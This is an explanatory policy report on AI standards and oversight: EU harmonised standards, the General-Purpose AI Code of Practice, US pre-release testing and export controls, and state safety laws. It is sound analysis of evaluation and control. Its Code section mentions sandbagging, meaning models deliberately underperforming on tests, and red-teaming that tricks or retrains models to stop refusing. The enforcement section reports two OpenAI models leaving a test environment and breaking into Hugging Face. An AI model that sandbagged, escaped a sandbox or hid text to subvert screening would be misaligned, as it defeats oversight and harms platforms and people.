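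So far, Portail Qualité's list of JTC 21's major texts contains no benchmark. The closest items are two standards in preparation, prEN 18281 on evaluating computer vision systems and ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating language systems. The language standard is relevant to the hiring tool, which now uses a language model. But even with a standard method, the company would still have to find its own job applications for testing, so two vendors could both follow the method and publish scores that a buyer cannot compare. An official set of applications with agreed answers would solve that problem, as long as developers could not train on it.

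### Who sets the pass mark

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 requires developers to set their own limits for test results. For each AI system, they must write test plans with methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The tests must be reproducible, suit the system's intended purpose, and cover misuse that the developer can reasonably foresee, such as employers using a shortlisting tool to reject people automatically.

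The hiring company might decide that the tool must find at least 60 per cent of the qualified people in a fresh set of 500 applications. If the tool finds only 54 per cent, it fails the company's own test. The company could lower the minimum to 50 per cent, but the draft also calls for version control and written evidence, so an auditor should be able to see the change and ask about it. The requirement mainly helps by making such changes harder to hide, and it does little to stop a company from choosing an easy minimum at the start.

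CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly requires developers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The developer identifies what could go wrong, estimates the risk, compares it with those criteria, reduces it where necessary and evaluates what remains, which the draft calls residual risk.

The draft has separate steps for each residual risk and for the overall residual risk. This matters because small risks add up. Suppose the hiring company's criterion allows a single fault to wrongly reject up to 3 per cent of qualified applicants, and it finds five independent faults that each reject 2 per cent. Each fault passes when checked alone, but together they reject almost 10 per cent, which the company would miss if it checked only individual faults.

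An acceptable level of risk is especially hard to set for fundamental rights. An engineer can estimate how often a machine will injure someone, but there is no agreement on how many unfair rejections a society should tolerate. The draft has an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights and another on the evidence for them. The annex on rights is informative, which in a standard means that it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

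The AI Act partly explains this reliance on the developer. Article 9 requires systems to be tested against metrics and thresholds that the developer has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The European Commission's standardisation request also describes harmonised standards as technology-neutral and performance-based. A single recall limit for hiring tools, exam software and medical devices would make little sense. A limit for hiring tools alone would be more reasonable, but JTC 21 is writing standards for all sectors, and its experts would need a political mandate to decide how many qualified applicants an employer may overlook.

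### Attacks, logs and human oversight

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is more specific about tests. It covers five problems from Article 15:

- In data poisoning, an attacker plants bad examples in the training data.
- In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a ready-made component that the developer builds on.
- In an adversarial attack, the attacker writes an input that makes the model go wrong, such as hidden white text in a CV.
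- In a confidentiality attack, the attacker extracts private information.
- Model flaws are weaknesses in the model that an attacker can exploit.

For each problem, the draft has clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. Other clauses cover tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests, confidentiality tests and red-teaming. One clause deals with how much the attacker knows, which can decide the result of a test. An applicant who has seen the tool's instructions can write much better hidden text than one who is guessing.

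According to its scope, the draft provides objective criteria for judging whether a security measure achieves its goal, and the testing chapter ends with a clause on acceptance criteria. This goes further than the risk management draft, which leaves the criteria to the developer. The draft also warns that no set of measures can guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, developers may use another and justify the choice in their technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while attack methods change so quickly, but two companies can conform after quite different tests.

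The logging draft comes closest to a fixed rule. In CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the developer answers questions about each hazardous situation, and the answers determine what the system must record. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the company must keep logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause. The draft doesn't specify a number of months, but a rejected applicant may learn only a year later that a tool made the decision, so deleting the logs after 30 days would be hard to defend.

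Logs can also support measurement after the sale. The draft's examples of events include changes in a system's performance and prediction accuracy. The hiring company could compare the tool's monthly shortlists with recruiters' later decisions and investigate if agreement dropped from 70 to 60 per cent.

The other two drafts in the series cover transparency (Part 2) and human oversight (Part 3). Part 2 supports the Act's rules on giving users, such as employers and recruiters, the information they need, including the system's limits. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body, invites comments on Part 3. The Act requires that people assigned to oversee a system can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The hiring company could test this by giving recruiters 20 wrongly rejected applications and counting how many rejections they overturn. If they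 overturn only two, leaving the final decision to a human offers applicants little protection.

The draft on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, adds a procedure for checking the evidence this work produces. It covers both self-assessment and assessment by a notified body, according to DIN.

### The bias draft and the job applicants

The draft standard on datasets, prEN 18284, defines metrics for qualities such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. The dataset draft relies on the bias draft, prEN 18283, for the Act's requirements on finding and correcting bias in data.

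According to DIN's summary, the bias draft covers bias in data and bias from design choices, such as the choice of algorithm, including bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". So the hiring company has to write down what it considers unfair before it can measure bias. The summary doesn't give a preferred measure of bias or a limit on it.

Suppose the company tests a new version of its tool on the same 1,000 applicants as before. All the people it shortlists are qualified.

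| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified, according to the company's labels | 140 | 60 |
| Shortlisted | 84 | 24 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 14% | 6% |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 60% | 40% |

The old version found half of the qualified people in each group, while the new one finds 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. This gap of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 7.6 points and a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 35 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Overall recall has still risen from 50 to 54 per cent, and a company that looked only at that figure would call the new version an improvement.

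Next the company checks its data. Experienced recruiters reread the applications and find 20 more qualified women, whom earlier recruiters had marked down for career breaks, but no more qualified men. Only 20 of the 1,000 labels were wrong, so the dataset scores 98 per cent for correctness, yet a quarter of the qualified women had been labelled unqualified. The tool shortlisted none of these 20 women, so its true recall for women is 24 out of 80, or 30 per cent, and the gap is 30 points.

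The company corrects the same mistake in its training labels and retrains the model. The tool now shortlists 84 men and 44 women, again all qualified, which is 60 per cent of the qualified men and 55 per cent of the qualified women. Under a rule that the women's rate must be at least 0.8 times the men's, the tool would pass if only qualified applicants were counted, because the ratio is 0.92. It would narrowly fail if all applicants were counted, because the rates are then 14 per cent for men and 11 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.79.

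Even without choosing a limit, a standard could help a lot here by requiring the company to report both ratios, check the labels separately for each group and explain any gap. If it only requires the company to apply its own specification, the company can choose the ratio of 0.92 and do nothing more. However, the company could not simply declare the original 20-point gap "wanted", because Article 10 of the Act requires developers to look for bias that may lead to illegal discrimination.

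*Standardised bias?* points out that the two texts on data and bias that Europe had already adopted were technical recommendations or specifications, not full standards. It also questions how far standardisation can deal with fundamental rights. The example supports part of that concern, because statistics can't determine which of the two ratios to use.

### Why Europe did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001

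The chapters of the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 largely match those of the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the drafters adapted several passages from it. One short passage on recording failures is identical in both.

ISO's general standard on risk, ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation's own objectives. The AI Act instead addresses harm to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The European draft standard on risk management makes this difference explicit by excluding "managing risk faced by organizations" from its scope.

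Suppose the hiring company learns of the 20-point gap and estimates a 1 per cent chance of a lawsuit that would cost €1 million. Its expected loss is €10,000. If fixing the tool would cost €50,000, a manager who considers only the company's finances won't fix it. But the tool has rejected 36 of the 60 women labelled as qualified, 12 more than it would have at the men's rate. The rejected women lose out whether or not anyone sues, and under the European draft, the company must evaluate that harm.

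This comparison slightly understates ISO/IEC 42001, which also directs companies to consider how their systems affect people. A conscientious company using it could repair the tool. But an organisation can use it to pursue many goals, while the EN 18286 draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. The draft adds a strategy for complying with the law and a chapter on operation and control, which covers monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Its table of matching clauses shows no equivalent for either in ISO/IEC 42001.

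The Joint Research Centre describes quality management and conformity assessment as the way to ensure that high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements. On that view, an authority will judge the hiring tool itself, so a well-run company is not enough. JTC 21 applied similar reasoning in 2024 when it declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the "specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024).

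There is a good case for adopting international texts anyway. ISO/IEC 42001 was available in 2023, almost three years before EN 18286. A company that sells in Europe, Japan and Canada would prefer one set of procedures and one audit, and small companies can least afford two of each. International committees also draw on experts from more countries. Europe could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 and added a short supplement on the Act's extra duties. This might have been quicker to write and easier to compare with practice elsewhere.

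A supplement would have worked less well for risk management, where the disagreement is about whose losses count. The method is built around the organisation's aims, so adding a chapter on fundamental rights could leave a company with two different answers about the same fault, as in the €50,000 repair. The case for international texts is much stronger for test methods, because metrics such as recall mean the same thing in every country. JTC 21 has largely accepted this. In 2024 Europe adopted an ISO/IEC specification on treating bias, and the standards on logging formats and language evaluation are joint texts with ISO and IEC.

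## Who decides how the most capable models are tested for danger?

Neither the United States nor the EU has a formal standard for testing the most capable AI models for danger. In the EU, developers choose most of the tests, and a voluntary code sets rules for the quality of the testing. In the United States, federal agencies test some models by agreement with the developers. Since August 2026, the US government has also had a framework for reviewing models before release, but it has not published the text.

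Both systems deal with general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the hiring tool, and with harms on a much larger scale than unfair hiring.

### The duty in the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting rule.

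Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but hardly any such protocols existed in 2024. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the EU was the only jurisdiction to require evaluations of general-purpose models, but that no standards existed to promote their quality. They proposed that a good evaluation should have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The EU's code later required the first three.

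Article 56 provides a temporary substitute for a standard. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, arranges for experts and companies to draw up codes of practice. A developer can use a code to show that it complies with Article 55 until a harmonised standard is available. The code has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard would have, because following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

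A harmonised standard for these models seems years away. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers ten areas, all for high-risk systems, and the Commission does not appear to have made a separate request for general-purpose models. Without one, it cannot write common specifications either, because Article 41 requires it to ask the standards bodies first. EN 18286, on quality management, took almost three and a half years from request to citation. At that speed, a request made in December 2026 would produce a usable standard in the spring of 2030.

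### From risk to release

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald et al., 2025) sets out its duties on safety and security. The Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting, and they revised the text several times after comments from developers, campaign groups and other specialists. National standards bodies vote on European standards but had no vote on the Code.

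A developer that follows the Code goes through six steps:

1. It writes a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large cyberattacks, and manipulation of people on a large scale. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health.
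3. It describes how each risk could lead to harm, gathers evidence from outside the company and tests the model. Some of the tests must be open-ended, so that testers can find problems nobody predicted.
4. It estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable under the criteria in its framework.
5. If the risk is not acceptable, it holds back, restricts or withdraws the model as necessary, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
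6. It reports to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, and continues to monitor the model afterwards.

The developer also runs lighter tests during development, at points that it chooses and justifies in advance.

For the four compulsory risks, the acceptance criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do. Suppose a developer worries that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It sets a tier at an uplift of 30 percentage points on a safe laboratory task and requires stronger safeguards for any model above it. In the small uplift study described earlier, the measured uplift of 20 points is below the tier, but the 95 per cent interval extends to more than 40.

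The Code requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, and for the possibility that testers missed some of what the model can do. A careful developer would therefore test more people or add the safeguards anyway. But the developer also chose the tier, and the same study would have looked reassuring if it had chosen 50 points. Under the Code, developers must justify their tiers in writing, and the AI Office can challenge that justification, but the Code sets no numbers. The European drafts for high-risk systems similarly leave the pass mark to developers.

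### Appendix 3

Appendix 3 of the Code sets the quality requirements for a full evaluation, beginning with internal validity, which means that a result is accurate for the conditions of the test. A developer can show this with a large enough sample, repeated runs under varied conditions, a close reading of the model's answers, and checks that the test questions were not in its training data. Several of these practices also appear in NIST's draft on benchmarks, AI 800-2.

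External validity depends on how closely the test resembles real use, as in NIST's draft. Suppose a model breaks into eight of ten practice networks that no one is defending. The developer would have to document that the networks had no defenders and consider how defenders would change the result. The developer could also add networks of different designs, because the Code mentions the diversity of the test environment as evidence of external validity.

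Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. This is difficult to combine with secrecy, because publishing a test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker. The Code therefore accepts other evidence, such as an independent party successfully repeating the test or the test materials being securely transferred to the AI Office.

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) had compiled practices for achieving the same three qualities two months earlier. It covers benchmarks and uplift studies from design to documentation, and draws on psychology, economics and biology as well as computing. The Code gives only examples of how a developer might demonstrate validity, rather than a checklist, so two companies can comply after running quite different tests, as they can under the European cybersecurity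 draft.

The rules on elicitation, or bringing out a model's abilities, are more demanding. Developers must use techniques at least as good as the state of the art and match the skill and effort of the people likely to misuse the model. If a model completes a cyberattack in 20 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that reported only the single-attempt success rate would greatly understate the danger.

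Evaluators also have to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They must test the safeguards as well as the model, for example by trying to trick the model into answering a forbidden question or retraining it to stop refusing.

The Code also requires testing teams to have technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk, which members can show with a doctorate, three years of relevant work or a well-known evaluation method they developed. They also need enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. According to the Code, 20 business days is a suitable period for most evaluations.

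### Outside evaluators and two exceptions

Developers must also bring in independent outside evaluators, who cannot depend on the developer financially or let it control their conclusions. A small testing firm that got nearly all its income from one developer would probably not qualify. The developer must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time. Outsiders often have much less access than a company's own staff, so they are more likely to miss something. The developer also may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without permission.

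A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is one of two exceptions.

The other exception applies when the new model is about as safe as an existing reference model, or safer. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially add to the risk, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more danger. The reference model can be one that went on sale before July 2025 without a full assessment under the Code, so a developer could skip a new evaluation by relying on a weak earlier one. This problem should shrink with time, because developers' leading models are now far more capable than those of mid-2025,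 which therefore cannot serve as references for them.

The Code provides for more outside testing after release. Developers must offer an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

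### What the AI Office receives

The developer's Model Report must contain all the evaluation results relevant to the risks and any available reports from outside evaluators. It must also explain how the tests worked and justify the decision to release the model. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those required by national security law. Developers generally have to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

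The report must also include at least five random samples of what the model received and produced in each relevant evaluation. Five samples are useful but too few to reveal most faults. If the model refused to answer in a tenth of the attempts, making it seem less capable than it is, five samples would have only a 41 per cent chance of including a refusal. The AI Office would need 29 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. It can ask for more samples, but it first needs a reason to suspect a problem.

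The public sees much less, because developers publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it. A hospital or bank choosing between two models may therefore be unable to compare their full test results.

The Code does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release, so millions of people could be using the model before an official has read about its tests. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report first.

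### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list, and neither are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by Article 55, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it must demonstrate compliance by other means. Signatories have a clearer route, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. Others have also begun to assess developers against the Code. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compares the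 outside testing of eight developers against Appendix 3, although four of them have not signed.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) sets out the powers that took effect on that date. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, require access to the model for that purpose, order the developer to correct a problem and have a model taken off the market. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as it is for most breaches of the rules on high-risk systems. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

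Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

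These powers are useful only if the AI Office learns about problems in time. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Under the Code, a signatory has five days to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days for a death.

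Staffing is another constraint. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting called for 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit. They had assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 calculations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or find a better test. If it does neither, the office could spend much of its time on models that are no longer especially capable.

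### Testing by agreement in the United States

American testing began with agreements between the government and individual companies. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and gave the institute no power to stop a release. CAISI has continued this work, running its own tests in addition to the developer's and sharing the results with the developer in confidence.

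CAISI leads an interagency taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members can contribute knowledge that companies lack. A developer can check whether its model repeats published facts about nuclear weapons, but only officials with access to secret information can recognise that a model has worked out something classified. The EU's Code suggests "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which test similar knowledge without using the secrets. These proxies are easier to share, though it is harder to establish that their results hold outside the test.

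Confidentiality makes companies more willing to hand over an unreleased model. It also prevents outsiders from checking the tests or learning from them. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need the company's cooperation to test them and could publish its findings more freely.

### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 2 June Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release.

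The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to protect government computers and critical infrastructure while keeping the country's lead in AI. Just Security, a law and policy website, notes that the word "voluntary" appears in both of the order's main provisions, the framework and a clearinghouse through which companies and the government can share information about software flaws. The order also rules out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

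The government took two months to work out the details. In late July it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. The government completed the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell which tests the government runs, which results would concern it or what it then asks a developer to do.

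Technology executives signed an accord with the administration at the end of September, but it did not settle in public who decides how the most capable models are tested for danger. Two weeks later, Conner (2026) still treated which models the framework covers and who has access to it as unknown in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare.

### The withdrawal of two models

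On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The Brennan Center (2026), a law institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because an online service cannot easily check each user's nationality. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. They returned on 1 July.

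On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

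### Is it licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the events of June and July amount to a licensing system, in which a company must get permission before it acts. No single step creates a licence, but a developer that has seen a rival lose two products knows what may happen if it refuses a request. Conner, who also wrote that article, makes the same argument in Lawfare. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, an institute with quite different politics, had also described the order as creating an involuntary system of approval.

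The order makes participation voluntary and states that it does not create a licensing system. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully create one without authority from Congress, and expects that courts would quickly block an attempt. But the Commerce Department did not need the order to restrict Anthropic's models, because it already had powers over exports. A court might strike down a licence requirement but uphold an export control with the same practical effect.

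There is strong evidence that the government was in effect licensing models in June and July, but weaker evidence that this is a permanent system. OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request and waited for approval before a full release, as a licensed company would. However, the evidence covers only two developers over a few weeks, and the government had not yet completed its framework. A published framework would help settle the question by showing whether a developer can decline a review, or release a model after an unfavourable one, without further consequences.

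Critics disagree about what went wrong. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let presidents temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government acted mainly because of its long dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Claude. It also reports Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

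Without a published test or threshold, outsiders have little basis for judging whether Anthropic's models were unusually dangerous or the company was just especially unpopular. A government could also use secret criteria to favour one developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for strengthening the order, argues that people should not have to trust institutions on such matters without evidence they can verify.

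### One model under both systems

Suppose a developer plans to release the same model in the United States and the European Union, and finds that it can break into well-defended company networks when its safeguards are off.

| | European Union, under the Code | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tests? | The developer, within the rules of Appendix 3; the AI Office can choose its own if it investigates | The developer for its own tests, and CAISI for the government's; the framework's rules are secret |
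| Who runs them? | The developer and, usually, independent evaluators; the AI Office if it investigates | The developer, and CAISI with help from other agencies |
| Who sees the results? | The AI Office sees the full report; the public may see a summary | The developer and the government |
| What follows from a bad result? | The developer must reduce the risk to a level it can justify before release; the Commission can order changes, withdraw the model or impose a fine | The agreements impose no penalty; the government can ask for a delay or use export controls |

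In the EU, the developer would decide whether its safeguards reduce the danger enough. It would test them against skilled attackers, have outsiders do the same and explain its conclusion in the Model Report. If the AI Office disagreed, it could demand more information, test the model and eventually order its withdrawal. The AI Office could use only the powers set out in the Act, and the developer could challenge its decision in court.

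In the United States, the government could examine the model itself up to 30 days before release, while the EU's Code provides only for a report by the day of release. Early access is an advantage because officials can try attacks the developer did not think of, and can ask for a delay while the model is still private. Thirty days is also about as long as the 20 business days that the Code describes as suitable for most evaluations. But developers in the US would know much less than under the Code about what counts as passing, and could not tell in advance whether a bad result would lead to a private conversation or a worldwide shutdown.

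The two systems could also interfere with each other. A signatory of the Code has to tell the AI Office whether input from outside bodies, including governments, influenced its decision to release a model. A signatory that delayed a launch at the US government's request would have to tell the AI Office. But the Code allows redactions that national security law requires. Conner also lists as an open question whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the AI Office might receive a report that leaves out the tests that most worried American officials.

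## When does voluntary guidance become binding in the United States?

Voluntary guidance becomes binding in the United States when a statute, regulation or contract requires someone to follow it. Even when guidance isn't binding, a court may use it to judge whether a company was careful. For AI, the clearest new duties come from state laws that require the largest developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them.

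### Federal regulations

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 wrote into law the preference for consensus standards in Circular A-119, the White House instruction described earlier. Under section 12(d), which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) quotes in a notice about the circular, agencies "shall use technical standards" from voluntary consensus bodies, with limited exceptions.

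OMB Circular A-119 calls the standards that agencies write for their own purposes "government-unique". NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is closer to that category than to a consensus standard, because NIST approved the text itself. If both documents suited an agency's purpose, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act would give it more reason to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a consensus standard, than NIST's framework. The Act does not give the agency any power over AI companies, which has to come from another statute.

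An agency with such power can incorporate a standard by reference, which means its regulation names the document instead of reprinting it. Federal law treats the document as officially published if it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected thereby" and the Director of the Federal Register approves. Incorporation normally covers only the edition the agency names, so a new edition has no legal force until the agency changes its rule.

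Congress can make a voluntary standard binding, as it did in 2008 with the American toy safety standard, ASTM F963. It also allowed revised editions to take effect unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejects them. Selling a toy that fails the standard is now illegal in the United States, whereas a European toy maker may use its own method if the toy meets the essential requirements.

Access to the text of standards has caused disputes in both the United States and the European Union. In 2023 a US federal appeals court held that Public.Resource.Org, one of the two organisations in the European case on toy standards, could post incorporated standards online for non-commercial purposes.

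No federal regulation seems to incorporate a general AI standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, so the hiring company does not yet face this kind of duty.

### Government contracts

An agency can make a NIST document binding by writing it into a contract. The Defense Department does this with NIST SP 800-171, a list of security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive information. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly misreports its compliance may have to pay three times the government's losses.

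The defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 for compliance with the NIST list, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told MORSECORP that its true score was −142, but the company did not correct the report for almost a year. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. The contract and the False Claims Act gave the NIST document legal force, although NIST itself had no power to punish the company.

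In April 2025, OMB issued two memoranda to agencies, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects, and the agency must keep monitoring the system once it is in use.

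A federal agency that used the hiring tool to shortlist applicants would very likely have to take these steps. It would need contract terms that let it do so, such as access to the company's test results. Neither memorandum makes NIST's risk framework a general condition of sale. An agency can use a test method from NIST, but the vendor has to follow it only if the contract requires it.

In December 2025 OMB added a memorandum on language models, M-26-04, which directs agencies to include contract terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It sets no numerical threshold for neutrality, so a vendor could be in breach even if it and the agency never agreed on how to measure neutrality.

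### State laws on the most capable models

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's governor signed a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as an emerging "de facto national standard" for what developers of the most advanced models must disclose.

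The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The act does not cover the hiring company, because the company builds on somebody else's model.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Illinois text defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". SB 53 has the same clause. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* summarises it as a duty to show "alignment" with national and international standards, but the clause is weaker, since a developer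 could arguably satisfy it by explaining that it had considered NIST's draft on benchmarks and found it unsuitable.

The developer's own commitments bind it more strictly. It must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and in Illinois it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to comply and up to $3 million for a later one. If a developer promises in its framework to follow NIST AI 800-2 whenever it runs a benchmark, it could be fined for not doing so, even though NIST offers the document for voluntary use. The same would be true of a promise to follow Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice, so a voluntary European text could become enforceable in Illinois.

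John Bailey defends this approach in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can and that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. A test method that a regulator fixed in 2025 might well have been useless a year later. But a developer can avoid trouble by promising little, since a commitment such as "We review relevant NIST guidance" is almost impossible to break. A developer can also weaken its framework, although in Illinois it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

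Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private lawsuits based on a breach. The California law has no comparable statement, which leaves slightly more room to argue that such lawsuits are allowed there.

### What would an auditor audit against?

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) recounts, but the final law omitted it.

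Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, where such standards cover how to gather evidence, stay independent and document the work. They don't cover how to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, or how much help is too much.

The auditor's criteria therefore have to come from the statute and the developer's framework. The statute lists subjects such as risk thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased models, but most of the detail is in the framework, and its wording determines how much an auditor can check.

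| Commitment in the framework | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| "We run an uplift study with at least 160 people in each group before release" | How many people took part, and when |
| "We follow NIST AI 800-2 when we run benchmarks" | Whether the developer defined what it was testing, recorded its protocol and reported uncertainty; many other points call for judgement |
| "We use appropriate tests consistent with industry practice" | Very little |

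Suppose the developer has also promised stronger safeguards for any model that raises a novice's success rate on a laboratory task by 30 percentage points. The auditor can check whether the developer measured the increase as promised and acted on the result. If the threshold should have been 15 points, the auditor may recommend a change, but the developer has still complied.

CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. In the same debate, a critic said nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Legislators then tightened the bill, partly on the advice of Anthropic, one of the companies it would cover. The revised bill requires auditors to have demonstrated competence,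 including experience working with specialists in the safety of these models. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

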